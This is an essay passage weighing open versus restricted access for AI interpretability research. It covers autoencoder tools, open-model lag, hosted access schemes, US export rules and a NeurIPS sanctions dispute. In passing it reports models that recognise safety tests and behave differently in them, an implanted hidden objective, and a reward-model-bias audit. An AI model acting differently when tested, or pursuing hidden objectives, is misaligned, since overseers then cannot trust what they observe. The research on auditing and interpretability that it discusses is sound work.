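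While Anthropic was working on NLAs, a researcher named Chalnev independently developed a very similar pair of models, also trained by reconstruction. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar idea in 2023. These cases show that good ideas can come from outside a company's project. But they also suggest that the company would have had the same ideas without outside help, so parallel invention is a rather weak argument that progress requires openness.

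The careers of the people involved support the argument for openness better. Kit Fraser-Taliente was an Anthropic Fellow when he invented the NLA method. Subhash Kantamneni, another of the paper's three joint first authors, had earlier tested sparse autoencoders in a MATS project with Neel Nanda. Both entered the field as the argument describes, going through a training programme before taking a leading part in research on Claude. But two people are not a representative sample, and either might have done as well by learning on a private model.

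Open models also contributed directly to the method. Anthropic's NLA team used a competitor's open model, Gemma-3-27B, while developing the tool for Claude. They noticed that a few of Gemma's activations were far larger than the rest and caused very large errors, so they changed the reward to reduce the effect of these outliers. The team later began scaling all activations to the same length, which made the change unnecessary for its original purpose, but they kept it. Informal tests suggest that removing it would make the descriptions more readable.

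The NLAs on Neuronpedia include two that Anthropic trained, for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Anyone can use them for free, up to a default limit of 120 requests an hour. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma NLA took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that comes to about $1,700, less than a MATS fellow's weekly computing allowance. The initial training and any failed runs would add to the cost.

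Other researchers soon questioned what the reconstruction score proves. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) asks what we can infer about each claim in a description from a score for the whole description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this with 40 conversations. When a scoring model compared the NLA's account of an activation with accounts of other activations, the correct account scored higher in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was a fluent version with one, two or four false claims, the true account scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

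The conceptual objection requires only the published description of the method, but experiments require a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and the model's activations, which outsiders can normally get only for an open model. Dan Mossing, who had worked on the original paper, and Marco Bazzani extended NLAs to use several layers and tokens at once and reduced the number of false claims in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They also found that long training can hurt performance on some auditing tasks, even though every score improves at first.

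Outsiders still can't check Anthropic's results on Claude itself, and sometimes can't reproduce the behaviour those results describe. In one of the NLA experiments, a hidden instruction that rewarded even numbers led Opus 4.6 to answer "42" when asked for an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this doesn't seem to happen through Claude's public service.

### The reappraisal of sparse autoencoders

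A method can also carry over to larger models without being very useful there. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Gemma Scope's first two authors, reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used for training. A linear probe is a much simpler tool that multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Partly because of this finding, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being.

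In the MATS project *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly found that simple methods matched autoencoders even at tasks where autoencoders had looked promising, such as identifying poor-quality data. They didn't rule out other uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well while missing most of the true features, much as an NLA can reconstruct its input well from a false description.

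These results raise the worry that researchers choose questions because public artifacts make them easy to study. A newcomer can load a Gemma Scope autoencoder with a few lines of code and ask what a feature stands for. Testing whether the feature helps detect dangerous requests better than a simpler method is much harder. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a companion post by Kantamneni's team, describes autoencoders as the field's "hot topic" for a year and a half, though few studies had rigorously compared them with standard methods. Potts urges researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of toy problems in the hope that someone else will apply the methods to something important.

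The availability of free tools can't fully explain why sparse autoencoders became popular, since Anthropic had its own models and chips and also invested heavily in the method. Free tools probably helped the fashion spread further, but they also made it easier to correct. A MATS project reached much the same conclusion as Google DeepMind at about the same time, and the researchers could publish it without asking a company whose method they were criticising.

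The doubts also applied, at least in part, to a closed model. In the audit of Claude 3.5 Haiku, sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help the agents in any of the arrangements Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried. The autoencoders had features for individual oddities, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. The audit was a different task from Kantamneni's earlier tests, so it doesn't replicate them, but it suggests that his habit of comparing a fashionable tool with alternatives was as useful on Claude as on public models.

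Google DeepMind didn't abandon the artifacts, and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after the reappraisal.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Using an index that combines many capability benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the lag were years, outsiders studying open models might be studying something quite unlike the current frontier.

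Other estimates are similar, though the lag depends on the task.

| Estimate | Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
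| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The other two Epoch AI figures come from *Open-weight models* (Epoch AI). The British figure comes from *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (Semafor, 2026), and the Mozilla figure comes from *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026).

A lag of four to seven months is short compared with the time it takes to develop an interpretability method. If a capability such as recognising a safety test appears first in closed models, outsiders will probably have an open model with a similar capability before they have worked out how to study it. But the lag estimates are based on benchmark scores. Two models can score equally well after very different training, so we can't tell from their scores whether the same circuit exists in both.

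The models that outsiders usually study are also much further behind the frontier than the best open models are. Gemma-2 2B came out in 2024 and wasn't near the frontier even then. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from a year earlier or less. Someone who still works on GPT-2 in 2026 could therefore run a more capable model on the same machine, and is choosing GPT-2 for its simplicity or the existing research on it.

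### Kimi K3 and the cost of size

Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, on 27 July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) acknowledges that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the best closed models at the time, in overall performance. The difference is tiny on some tests, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. Moonshot AI reports a score of 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone may now examine the internals of a model close to the frontier, but most universities can't afford to run it.

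K3's weights take up four bits each, so they fill about 1.4 terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes at least 18 just to hold the model. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for efficient use. Solaiman and colleagues' early-2025 calculation for Llama 3.1 405B implies a price of $25,000 a chip. At that price, 18 chips would cost $450,000 and 64 would cost $1.6 million, not counting servers.

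Training analysis tools would cost even more. Each K3 activation contains 7,168 numbers, twice as many as in Gemma 2 9B. Storing activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in one layer, as Lieberum and colleagues did for Gemma, would take about 200 tebibytes at the same precision, and K3 has 93 layers. A group could use less text or study only a few layers, but it would give up the complete coverage that made Gemma Scope useful.

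K3's design creates further work. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. K3's layers can also select what to retrieve from earlier layers, which *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes as a new channel along the depth of the model. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 replaces ordinary attention with a form that keeps a fixed-size summary of the preceding text. Those layers don't provide a ready-made list of weights over earlier words, which Wang and colleagues used to see GPT-2's heads attending to "Mary". Every layer but one also divides much of its work among 896 "experts" and selects 16 of them for each token. Circuit tracing could perhaps treat these selections as fixed, as it does with attention, but someone would have to adapt the software and check the results. Barez and colleagues list transferring methods beyond transformers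 as one of the field's open problems.

K3 will therefore bring in few new researchers, who will keep learning on models that fit on a laptop or a single chip. Its value is in testing whether findings from those smaller models carry over. A well-funded group could check whether refusal directions, circuits or NLAs behave in K3 as they do in Gemma, and publish the results. Before K3, only a company's own staff could make that comparison on a model so close to the frontier. A university that can't afford to run K3 would need someone else to host it and allow experiments on its activations.

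## Access for chosen researchers instead of everyone

A university that can't afford to run Kimi K3 could experiment on a copy that someone else hosts, but only if the host agrees. In several arrangements between secrecy and full openness, someone similarly decides who may use a model, a set of files or an unpublished finding. If one of these arrangements could give enough researchers access, the argument for openness would justify wide access but not access for everyone.

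### Hosted access to open models

The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) hosts downloadable models, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and lets researchers experiment on their internals for free. Northeastern University developed it with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, funds it.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain how this access works in *NNsight and NDIF*. A researcher writes code with the NNsight library to read or change a model's activations. NNsight records the steps as a graph and sends it to the NDIF server, which carries them out while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. The graph can't contain loops, so nobody can change an early layer using a value that a later layer hasn't computed yet. In one example, a few lines of code set three neurons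 in Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model processes "The truth is the". The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

Many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model because each experiment changes only its own run, not the stored weights. Anthropic had a similar internal system, Garçon, by 2021, but it let researchers run any code, so each needed a separate copy of the model. Sharing is cheaper, and in tests with the indirect-object sentences from the GPT-2 study, patching models with at least 3 billion parameters was also faster through NDIF than on a local cluster.

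Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built the system partly because outsiders were studying weak models. They looked at 184 interpretability papers and compared the largest open model in each. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Much better open models existed by then, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that engineering and infrastructure problems were also holding researchers back.

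To use a model on NDIF, a researcher first needs permission from the model's maker, which comes through Hugging Face, the site where most companies post open models. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the NSF-funded computers are also restricted to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NDIF's *Get Started* describes all the hosted models as "open for public use", though that may refer to the models and not to the computers. It appears that a student at an American college can register without publications, but a beginner in Lagos with no American contacts can't register. The beginner can still install NNsight and run it on a laptop.

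NDIF's server code is free too, and a group at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany used it to build a European counterpart. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) reports on a six-week pilot on eight Nvidia chips. The team chose 16 of 29 applicants, and those chosen came from seven countries. Applicants needed a European affiliation and a clear focus on interpretability. The team favoured people with demonstrable expertise whose experiments needed a lot of computing power but could run on the available chips.

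The pilot worked reasonably well. Requests rose from a few a day in mid-May to more than 700 on one day in late June, although some downloads of activations took half an hour and models occasionally froze. About half of those who gave feedback thought the service had saved them 10% to 30% of their time, and a third thought it had saved them 30% to 50%. Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants responded, and the percentages they report are consistent with a group of six respondents.

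The pilot's selection rules, which existed because chips were scarce, would have excluded most beginners. The 13 unsuccessful applicants could still download every model on the server. One of the most used was GPT-2 small, which runs on a laptop. The pilot therefore shows that a small team can run hosted access for selected experts, but not what would happen to the field if hosted access were the only kind.

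### Hosting a closed model

Neither service includes Claude or any other closed model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage companies to use their system, which they say wouldn't require companies to give up their weights. An earlier paper on controlled access for research, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), examined what outside researchers would need from models that companies had decided not to release.

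One reason companies hesitate to grant access is the risk of theft. Someone who can freely query activations and gradients may be able to work out some of the model's parameters, or even its weights, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Keeping the model on the company's servers or having researchers work on site reduces this risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* and describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access for fear of leaks, but evaluators can't do their jobs properly without it. Their remedies include giving each evaluator only the access a task requires, for a limited time.

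Most of the pressure for deeper access comes from professional evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations currently rely on text-only access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this is becoming inadequate because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. If companies agreed to deeper access, a few organisations could check claims about the internals of closed models, which nobody outside can do at present. This would help with scrutiny but would do little for a student learning to patch an attention head.

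### What laboratories offer outsiders

The companies' open programmes for outside researchers mostly provide credit for their ordinary services. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describe two of these programmes, and The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describe two others.

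| Programme | What it offers | Who can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, External Researcher Access | $1,000 of credit for public models | Researchers on AI safety topics Anthropic considers important, in countries where Claude is available |
| OpenAI, Researcher Access | Up to $1,000 of credit for public models | People at research organisations, in countries OpenAI supports |
| Anthropic, AI for Science | Up to $20,000 of credit a month | Selected researchers, but not from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries |
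| Anthropic, pilot with usage data (2026) | Private analysis of about 250,000 conversations | Groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR |

In each case the company decides, and none of the four provides the activations that mechanistic work requires.

Companies have sometimes given individuals much deeper access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research. A commenter on the 2026 forum post *Model access for third-parties* recalls that outsiders could get the unpolished base version of GPT-4 around 2023 "by sending a slack message". Another commenter agrees but says that access to unreleased models has since become much harder to get and may now require government approval.

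Informal access of that sort is quick, and probably sensible when a company already trusts the person, but a researcher has to know whom to message. The post proposes that companies give outside safety groups the same models as their own staff, and its long list of candidates includes academics and independent interpretability researchers. But it leaves out the general public, and it acknowledges that three to five organisations might account for most of the benefit. That could be right for safety work in general, but it would fail as a way of finding new interpretability researchers, because the list doesn't include any.

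### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also start with a small audience and widen it. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, withholding the full version in 2019 because it feared misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It released the full version later that year.

Murati, who worked at OpenAI then, now runs Thinking Machines Lab. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a more deliberate version of the idea. The developer tests the model, then chooses the most open option the evidence supports. Early stages might involve a monitored service, fine-tuning (further training) on the company's servers, or access for vetted people who work on defences. Each stage provides evidence for the next. The company admits that outsiders need capable models to prepare defences, but that with every increase in access, more people could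 misuse them.

The company has applied the testing part of its policy to its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling and looked for problems ranging from help with biological weapons to sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. It concluded that neither would add material risk beyond that of existing open models, and released the weights of both. So far, everyone has ended up with access under the policy. The harder case would be a model that fails the test and stays in an early stage for a year or two.

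Such a delay would do little harm to beginners, who mostly learn on small models that are already public. It would harm established researchers more, because the early stages that Thinking Machines Lab mentions would let them see what the model writes and retrain it, but not necessarily read its activations. A developer could prevent most of that harm by adding a stage that gives researchers hosted access to the model's internals.

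### Sharing findings within a closed community

The proposals from Nate Soares and from Hobbhahn and Chan concern findings, which are harder to control than models. Soares thinks interpretability could eventually produce insights that help companies build much stronger AI. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he supports a network that people from different organisations could join by promising not to use what they learn to advance AI's capabilities. Members would share freely with one another. He doesn't say who would admit them or what would happen to someone who broke the promise.

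Soares says openly that the field's growth is important and that closure would hinder it. He also guesses that current research is not close to a dangerous insight, so he doesn't ask everyone to stop publishing now. Elsewhere he said he would create a large closed community if he had "magic coordination powers".

Without magic, size works against secrecy. If each of *n* members has a probability *p* of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

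1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p*, each member's chance of leaking in a given year, is one in a thousand, which is an invented and fairly generous figure. A group of 50 would have about a 5% chance of a leak each year, and a community of 2,000 about an 86% chance. Not every leak would matter, and colleagues might notice some in time. Still, a group small enough to keep a secret is unlikely to be the large, thriving community that Soares wants. Members also change jobs, as the MATS alumni who moved into improving AI's capabilities did, and they take their knowledge with them.

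Hobbhahn and Chan make a more modest proposal that researchers publish most work widely, but first show a result to a few trusted people and organisations if it seems likely to help people build stronger models. The researchers themselves would decide which results to treat this way, although Hobbhahn and Chan concede that the effects are often hard to predict. They also think a few publications will account for most of the good or harm, so a series of harmless papers is poor evidence that the next one will be harmless.

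This would leave nearly all of the field's teaching material public, so at first sight it is much kinder to newcomers. But the results that researchers would most want to hold back may also be the best recruiters. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, James Payor argued that Anthropic should not have published its early work on the circuits of transformers, though he thought the work was great. Another participant replied that the obvious benefit was getting many researchers hooked on the subject. (Both may be right, since a striking result attracts people who want to understand models and people who want to improve them.)

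Nobody in these exchanges could name a working closed network that spans several organisations. When someone asked how one might operate, Payor said he mostly meant keeping work inside one research group. He wondered about a private forum where authors choose their readers and readers sign an agreement, but couldn't picture it working. A commenter on Soares's post suggested confidentiality agreements, a central list of trusted people and a forum off the public internet, but expected these measures to make research less efficient.

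Perhaps the closest comparison is the mechanistic interpretability community in its early years, before it published much at academic conferences. It grew, but it also reinvented existing methods and remained unknown to many academics. A community that actually excluded outsiders would presumably have more of both problems.

### Checking people nobody knows

Programs that give access only to chosen researchers need a way to judge applicants, and newcomers have little record to judge. Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes*, an earlier version of its application instructions, asked for the applicant's institution and role, profiles on professional sites, and links to their most relevant alignment research. Someone who needs access to do their first research project has no earlier research to link to.

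Suppose 1,000 beginners want to use a new set of tools, and 20 of them would go on to do important work. With open access, all 20 can start. A committee that admits 100 of the beginners at random would get about two of the 20. To get 15, it would have to choose seven and a half times better than chance, before any of the 20 had done that work.

Checking applications also takes a lot of staff time. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month for its $1,000 credits and doesn't reply individually to those it rejects. Spending ten minutes on each of 2,000 applications would take 333 hours, about the monthly work of two full-time employees. That is reasonable for valuable access to a closed model, but makes little sense for a free download that a beginner might only try for an evening.

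Defenders of selective access can reply that it already recruits people. Payor preferred invitation-only workshops to publicity that also reaches people who want to improve AI's capabilities. The Anthropic Fellows programme is better evidence. Anthropic reports successful Fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, so programmes like this can evidently find people who have never worked on AI.

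Public models help access programmes find researchers, because applicants can practise on these models first. If the models disappeared, a programme could still recruit by setting a programming test or interviewing promising physicists. But it would depend more on credentials and personal recommendations, and fewer applicants would know from experience whether they enjoyed the work.

Most established contributors could pass a reasonable check. Wang and colleagues worked at a known safety organisation, the Gemma Scope team worked at Google, and Hanna and Piotrowski were in a programme that had already selected them. If a restriction began tomorrow, nearly all of today's productive researchers would probably keep their access. But problems would appear several years later, when the field needed people to succeed them.

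How hard it is to get access depends on what applicants are checked for. ALCF's *NAIRR Program* describes an American scheme that reviews proposals and requires applicants to be based in the United States at a US institution. ACCESS (2025), a network of NSF-funded research computers, bars people associated with organisations on several US government lists. An unknown undergraduate would struggle with a review of research proposals but would probably pass a check against a list. Access rules can therefore exclude particular people or organisations without requiring applicants to have a reputation.

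Hosted access makes admitting newcomers easier, because the host doesn't have to settle everything in advance. It can give an unknown person a small quota, watch for misuse, and then either allow larger experiments or close the account. No company seems to have tried staged access of this kind for the internals of a closed model, but it is the best way to handle newcomers. The first stage would need to be open to anyone.

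### A thought experiment: Gemma Scope for allies only

Anyone can browse Gemma Scope 2 on Neuronpedia, and Chanin and colleagues link to the files on Hugging Face. Suppose instead that Google had offered the files only to registered researchers living in the United States and allied countries. To register, a person would have to prove their identity and find someone at a research institution to vouch for them. Neuronpedia would have to apply the same rule. The Gemma 3 models would still be free to download.

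Undergraduates are eligible. A student taking a machine-learning course needs her professor to sign a form, which delays her by a few days. A biology student who has just come across Neuronpedia may not know anyone who could sign, and may not yet care enough to ask. Once registered, neither student loses anything. A university or a course such as ARENA could also register whole classes, which would remove most of the inconvenience for students already on a course.

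A self-taught engineer in Lagos meets neither requirement, since Nigeria has no defence treaty with the United States and he has no institution. He can still do ARENA's exercises on GPT-2, record Gemma 3's activations on his own computer, and train a small autoencoder. He could even do replications like Zach Goldfine's, which needed open models but not Google's autoencoders. But he can't look up a feature in a few seconds or trace a circuit with transcoders that would cost him far too much to train. If he gives up, nobody will know whether the field has lost a good researcher.

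For a Chinese doctoral student in Boston, everything depends on a detail of the rule. She lives in the United States and her supervisor can vouch for her, so she qualifies, just as she would qualify for NDIF through her university. If the rule went by nationality, she would be the only person in her group without the files. The group would have to keep its shared folders from her or do without Gemma Scope 2. She might change her subject, and her colleagues would lose a collaborator in the middle of a project. (Whether the law already requires distinctions of this kind is a separate matter.)

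The rule was meant to stop a group in Shanghai. That group loses time and money but can still do the research, because the method and Gemma 3 are both public. It could train its own autoencoders, as He and colleagues did for Qwen3, though matching Google's whole release would be much harder. The field loses whatever the group would have published using Google's files, and the group has less reason to share its own.

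The restriction probably wouldn't hold for long. With 2,000 registered users and the earlier odds of one in a thousand, the chance of a leak within a year is again about 86%, and a single copy on a file-sharing site would be enough. After that, the rule would keep out casual beginners more reliably than the rival it was aimed at, because the people most likely to have the files would be those who want them badly and don't mind breaking the terms. The Shanghai group could have somebody searching for a copy within hours. The biology student in Ohio wouldn't look for one, and the engineer in Lagos might avoid it for fear of spoiling a later job application.

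Google could keep the files on its own servers and let users run experiments on them there. Users would then have no files to copy, but they could still lend out their accounts or run experiments for friends. The Shanghai group could also still train its own autoencoders. To prevent that, Google would have had to keep Gemma 3 closed as well, and then the student in Ohio could not have started on her laptop.

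### Which benefits need openness to everyone

Beginners' access is the hardest to restrict without loss. They need small models, working tools, tutorials and published methods, whether downloaded or hosted, without having to persuade anyone that they deserve them. Much of this material is already public and can't be withdrawn, so even a fairly secretive field could keep training people with it for some years, but it would become outdated. Someone who learned only on GPT-2 and the autoencoders of 2024 would know nothing about natural language autoencoders, so new methods, including some of the good ones, need to be made public from time to time.

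Unplanned uses need easy access more than universal access. No committee could have foreseen what Hanna and Piotrowski would do with Google's transcoders, but they could still have gotten access through an automatic form that asked for a name and an employer. Most of the users who improve shared software could get access the same way, although having no checks is the simplest way to attract them.

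Experiments on very large models require access for many researchers, but not for everyone. Few people can use a model like Kimi K3 well, and most of them have some research record by the time they need it, so a host could reasonably ask them for a research proposal. Checking a company's claims about a closed model requires even fewer people, provided the company can't choose only friendly researchers or end their access when they find something embarrassing. For open models, copies held by several independent universities would protect critics from losing access about as well as a public download would.

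Even the first steps require openness to unknown people, but not necessarily to people from every country. A service could accept any beginner from 50 countries without asking for credentials and still have a large supply of newcomers. How much the field loses by excluding the other countries depends on how many of its researchers, models and ideas come from them.

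## Whether export rules, sanctions and conferences can shut a country out

A company's terms of service can bar users from a particular country. The US government has stronger tools in export controls, which restrict what people may send abroad, and sanctions, which restrict whom Americans may deal with. Officials have used both against Chinese technology companies, but neither was designed for a field that mostly produces papers, code and downloadable files.

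### What US export rules leave alone

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on exporting goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. They cover software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use something, so they could in principle apply to an autoencoder or a circuit-tracing program.

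US export rules exempt unclassified technology and software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the regulation. Posting the material on a public website or handing it out at an open conference meets this condition. A researcher may also send an unpublished manuscript or dataset to foreign co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers, provided the intention is to make it public if it is accepted. The exceptions concern some encryption software and files for making gun parts, not AI.

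BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts results from the EAR even before publication, provided the researchers intend to publish them. "Fundamental research" means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Most academic interpretability research fits this definition. A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, but a result can become subject to the EAR if the researchers decide to restrict it.

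The exemption for published material therefore requires the material to be open to everyone, so a developer can't exclude one country and keep the exemption. In the earlier thought experiment, Google offered Gemma Scope only to registered users in allied countries. Those users couldn't pass the files on, so Google would not have "published" them, and the EAR would still apply. If Google posted the same files on a public website, the EAR would not apply even to a download in Shanghai.

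Google might not need a licence for the restricted version. That depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it, and BIS doesn't appear to have a control specifically for interpretability tools. A company can probably keep such a tool private and still send it to colleagues in most countries. If the government decided that China must not have the tool, BIS could control unpublished copies, but anyone entitled to publish the tool could end that control by publishing it.

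Classification would be stricter. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts, quotes a standing US policy that makes classification the way to control information from federally funded fundamental research when national security requires control. Classifying an interpretability project could keep its findings from China, but also from nearly every student and independent researcher elsewhere.

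### A research group with foreign students

Export rules also apply inside the United States. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the country. This is called a "deemed export" because the rules treat it as an export to that person's country. A professor in Boston can therefore export source code to China by showing it to a Chinese student.

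If a company lent a university group unpublished source code, and BIS had decided that sending this code to China required a licence, the requirement would affect the group's members differently. BIS has made no such decision about interpretability code.

| Member | How the rules treat showing her the code |
|---|---|
| Born in China, now a US citizen | Not an export |
| Indian citizen with US permanent residence | Not an export |
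| Chinese citizen on a student visa | An export to China, so a licence is required |
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada | Usually an export to Canada |

The last case follows from the general policy in *Deemed exports* that BIS treats a person as belonging to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If someone's status is uncertain, BIS looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties.

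The exemption for fundamental research wouldn't help the student on the visa, because it covers the results of research, not controlled material supplied for the work. The group could publish its paper, but she couldn't see the code behind it until a licence arrived. The Chinese doctoral student in the Gemma Scope example would likewise lose her access if BIS controlled such material for China.

The professor could agree to run the project without her, but according to Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental Research Exclusion*, a project can't claim the exemption if the researchers have accepted citizenship-based limits on who may join the team. Virginia Tech's *Guidance on Fundamental Research* warns that controlled projects may need export-control training for every participant and a technology control plan, which sets out who may see the material and how the group will protect it. Many professors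 would sensibly avoid this by using Gemma instead.

### The withdrawn rule on model weights

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. It exempted organisations based in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, if they met certain conditions. This was a serious attempt to share weights with only some countries, but the favoured group was small and left out India, Poland and Nigeria.

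Open-weight models needed no licence. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes BIS as writing that the economic and social benefits of publishing their weights "currently outweigh the risks". A laboratory could therefore have published its weights without a licence, but would generally have needed one to share them privately with ten universities in India.

Published models also affected which closed models the rule covered. *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the rule did not cover any closed model trained with less computation than the most advanced published model. A Chinese company could therefore have removed some American models from US export control by publishing a larger model of its own.

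The rule added no restrictions on using a model through an online service. So the easiest lawful way to include foreign researchers might have been to let them run experiments on the activations of a hosted model, provided they couldn't extract the weights.

Developers had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but two days before that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. Kirkland & Ellis (2025) told clients that BIS's planned withdrawal of the rule included the controls on closed weights. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

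The November rule that replaced it deals with computing power, like the chip controls that Amodei supports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gave 19 November as the expected start date. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 16,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Anthropic used 16 for the reinforcement learning of its natural language autoencoder for Gemma. A Chinese group could rent that many and stay far below the threshold, although the threshold applies to the combined use of all a data centre's Chinese corporate customers.

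### The order against Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" anywhere access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason for the order. Anthropic believed officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards.

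Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch both models off for every customer because it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so a British interpretability researcher there without US permanent residence could not lawfully study the company's newest models.

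Two weeks later, a second letter exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Checking nationality may still be possible. A company with several months' notice could ask for passports, and blocking one country is easier than blocking every foreigner. But people get around country blocks. The House committees that investigated Chinese models described Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

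The order's legal theory could matter more to interpretability than the interruption did. Lawyers at Mayer Brown note in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq, that BIS had long advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The order treated access to a model through an online service as an export. If that view prevailed, a company offering hosted access to the internals of a controlled model might need a licence for each foreign researcher. A service that hosts published weights, such as NDIF, would have a much stronger case for exemption. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, called the order unprecedented, so a single order that lasted less than three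 weeks is weak evidence of what the law allows.

### The NeurIPS dispute

Sanctions name particular people and organisations, so they could exclude Huawei, for example, without excluding every Chinese student. NeurIPS, which hosted the mechanistic interpretability workshop in December 2025, briefly seemed to exclude people and organisations on this basis.

On 23 March 2026, according to the timeline in *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), the new NeurIPS handbook included a clause stating that US law required the conference to reject submissions from sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a US government search tool. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reports that this effectively barred companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

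The China Computer Federation, a professional society, urged researchers to disengage unless the rule changed. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) mentions resignations by senior researchers. On 27 March the much larger China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) announced a boycott, under which it would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and stop counting NeurIPS papers when it assessed their work. *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) quotes CAST's charge that the organisers had brought "political hegemony into academic exchanges".

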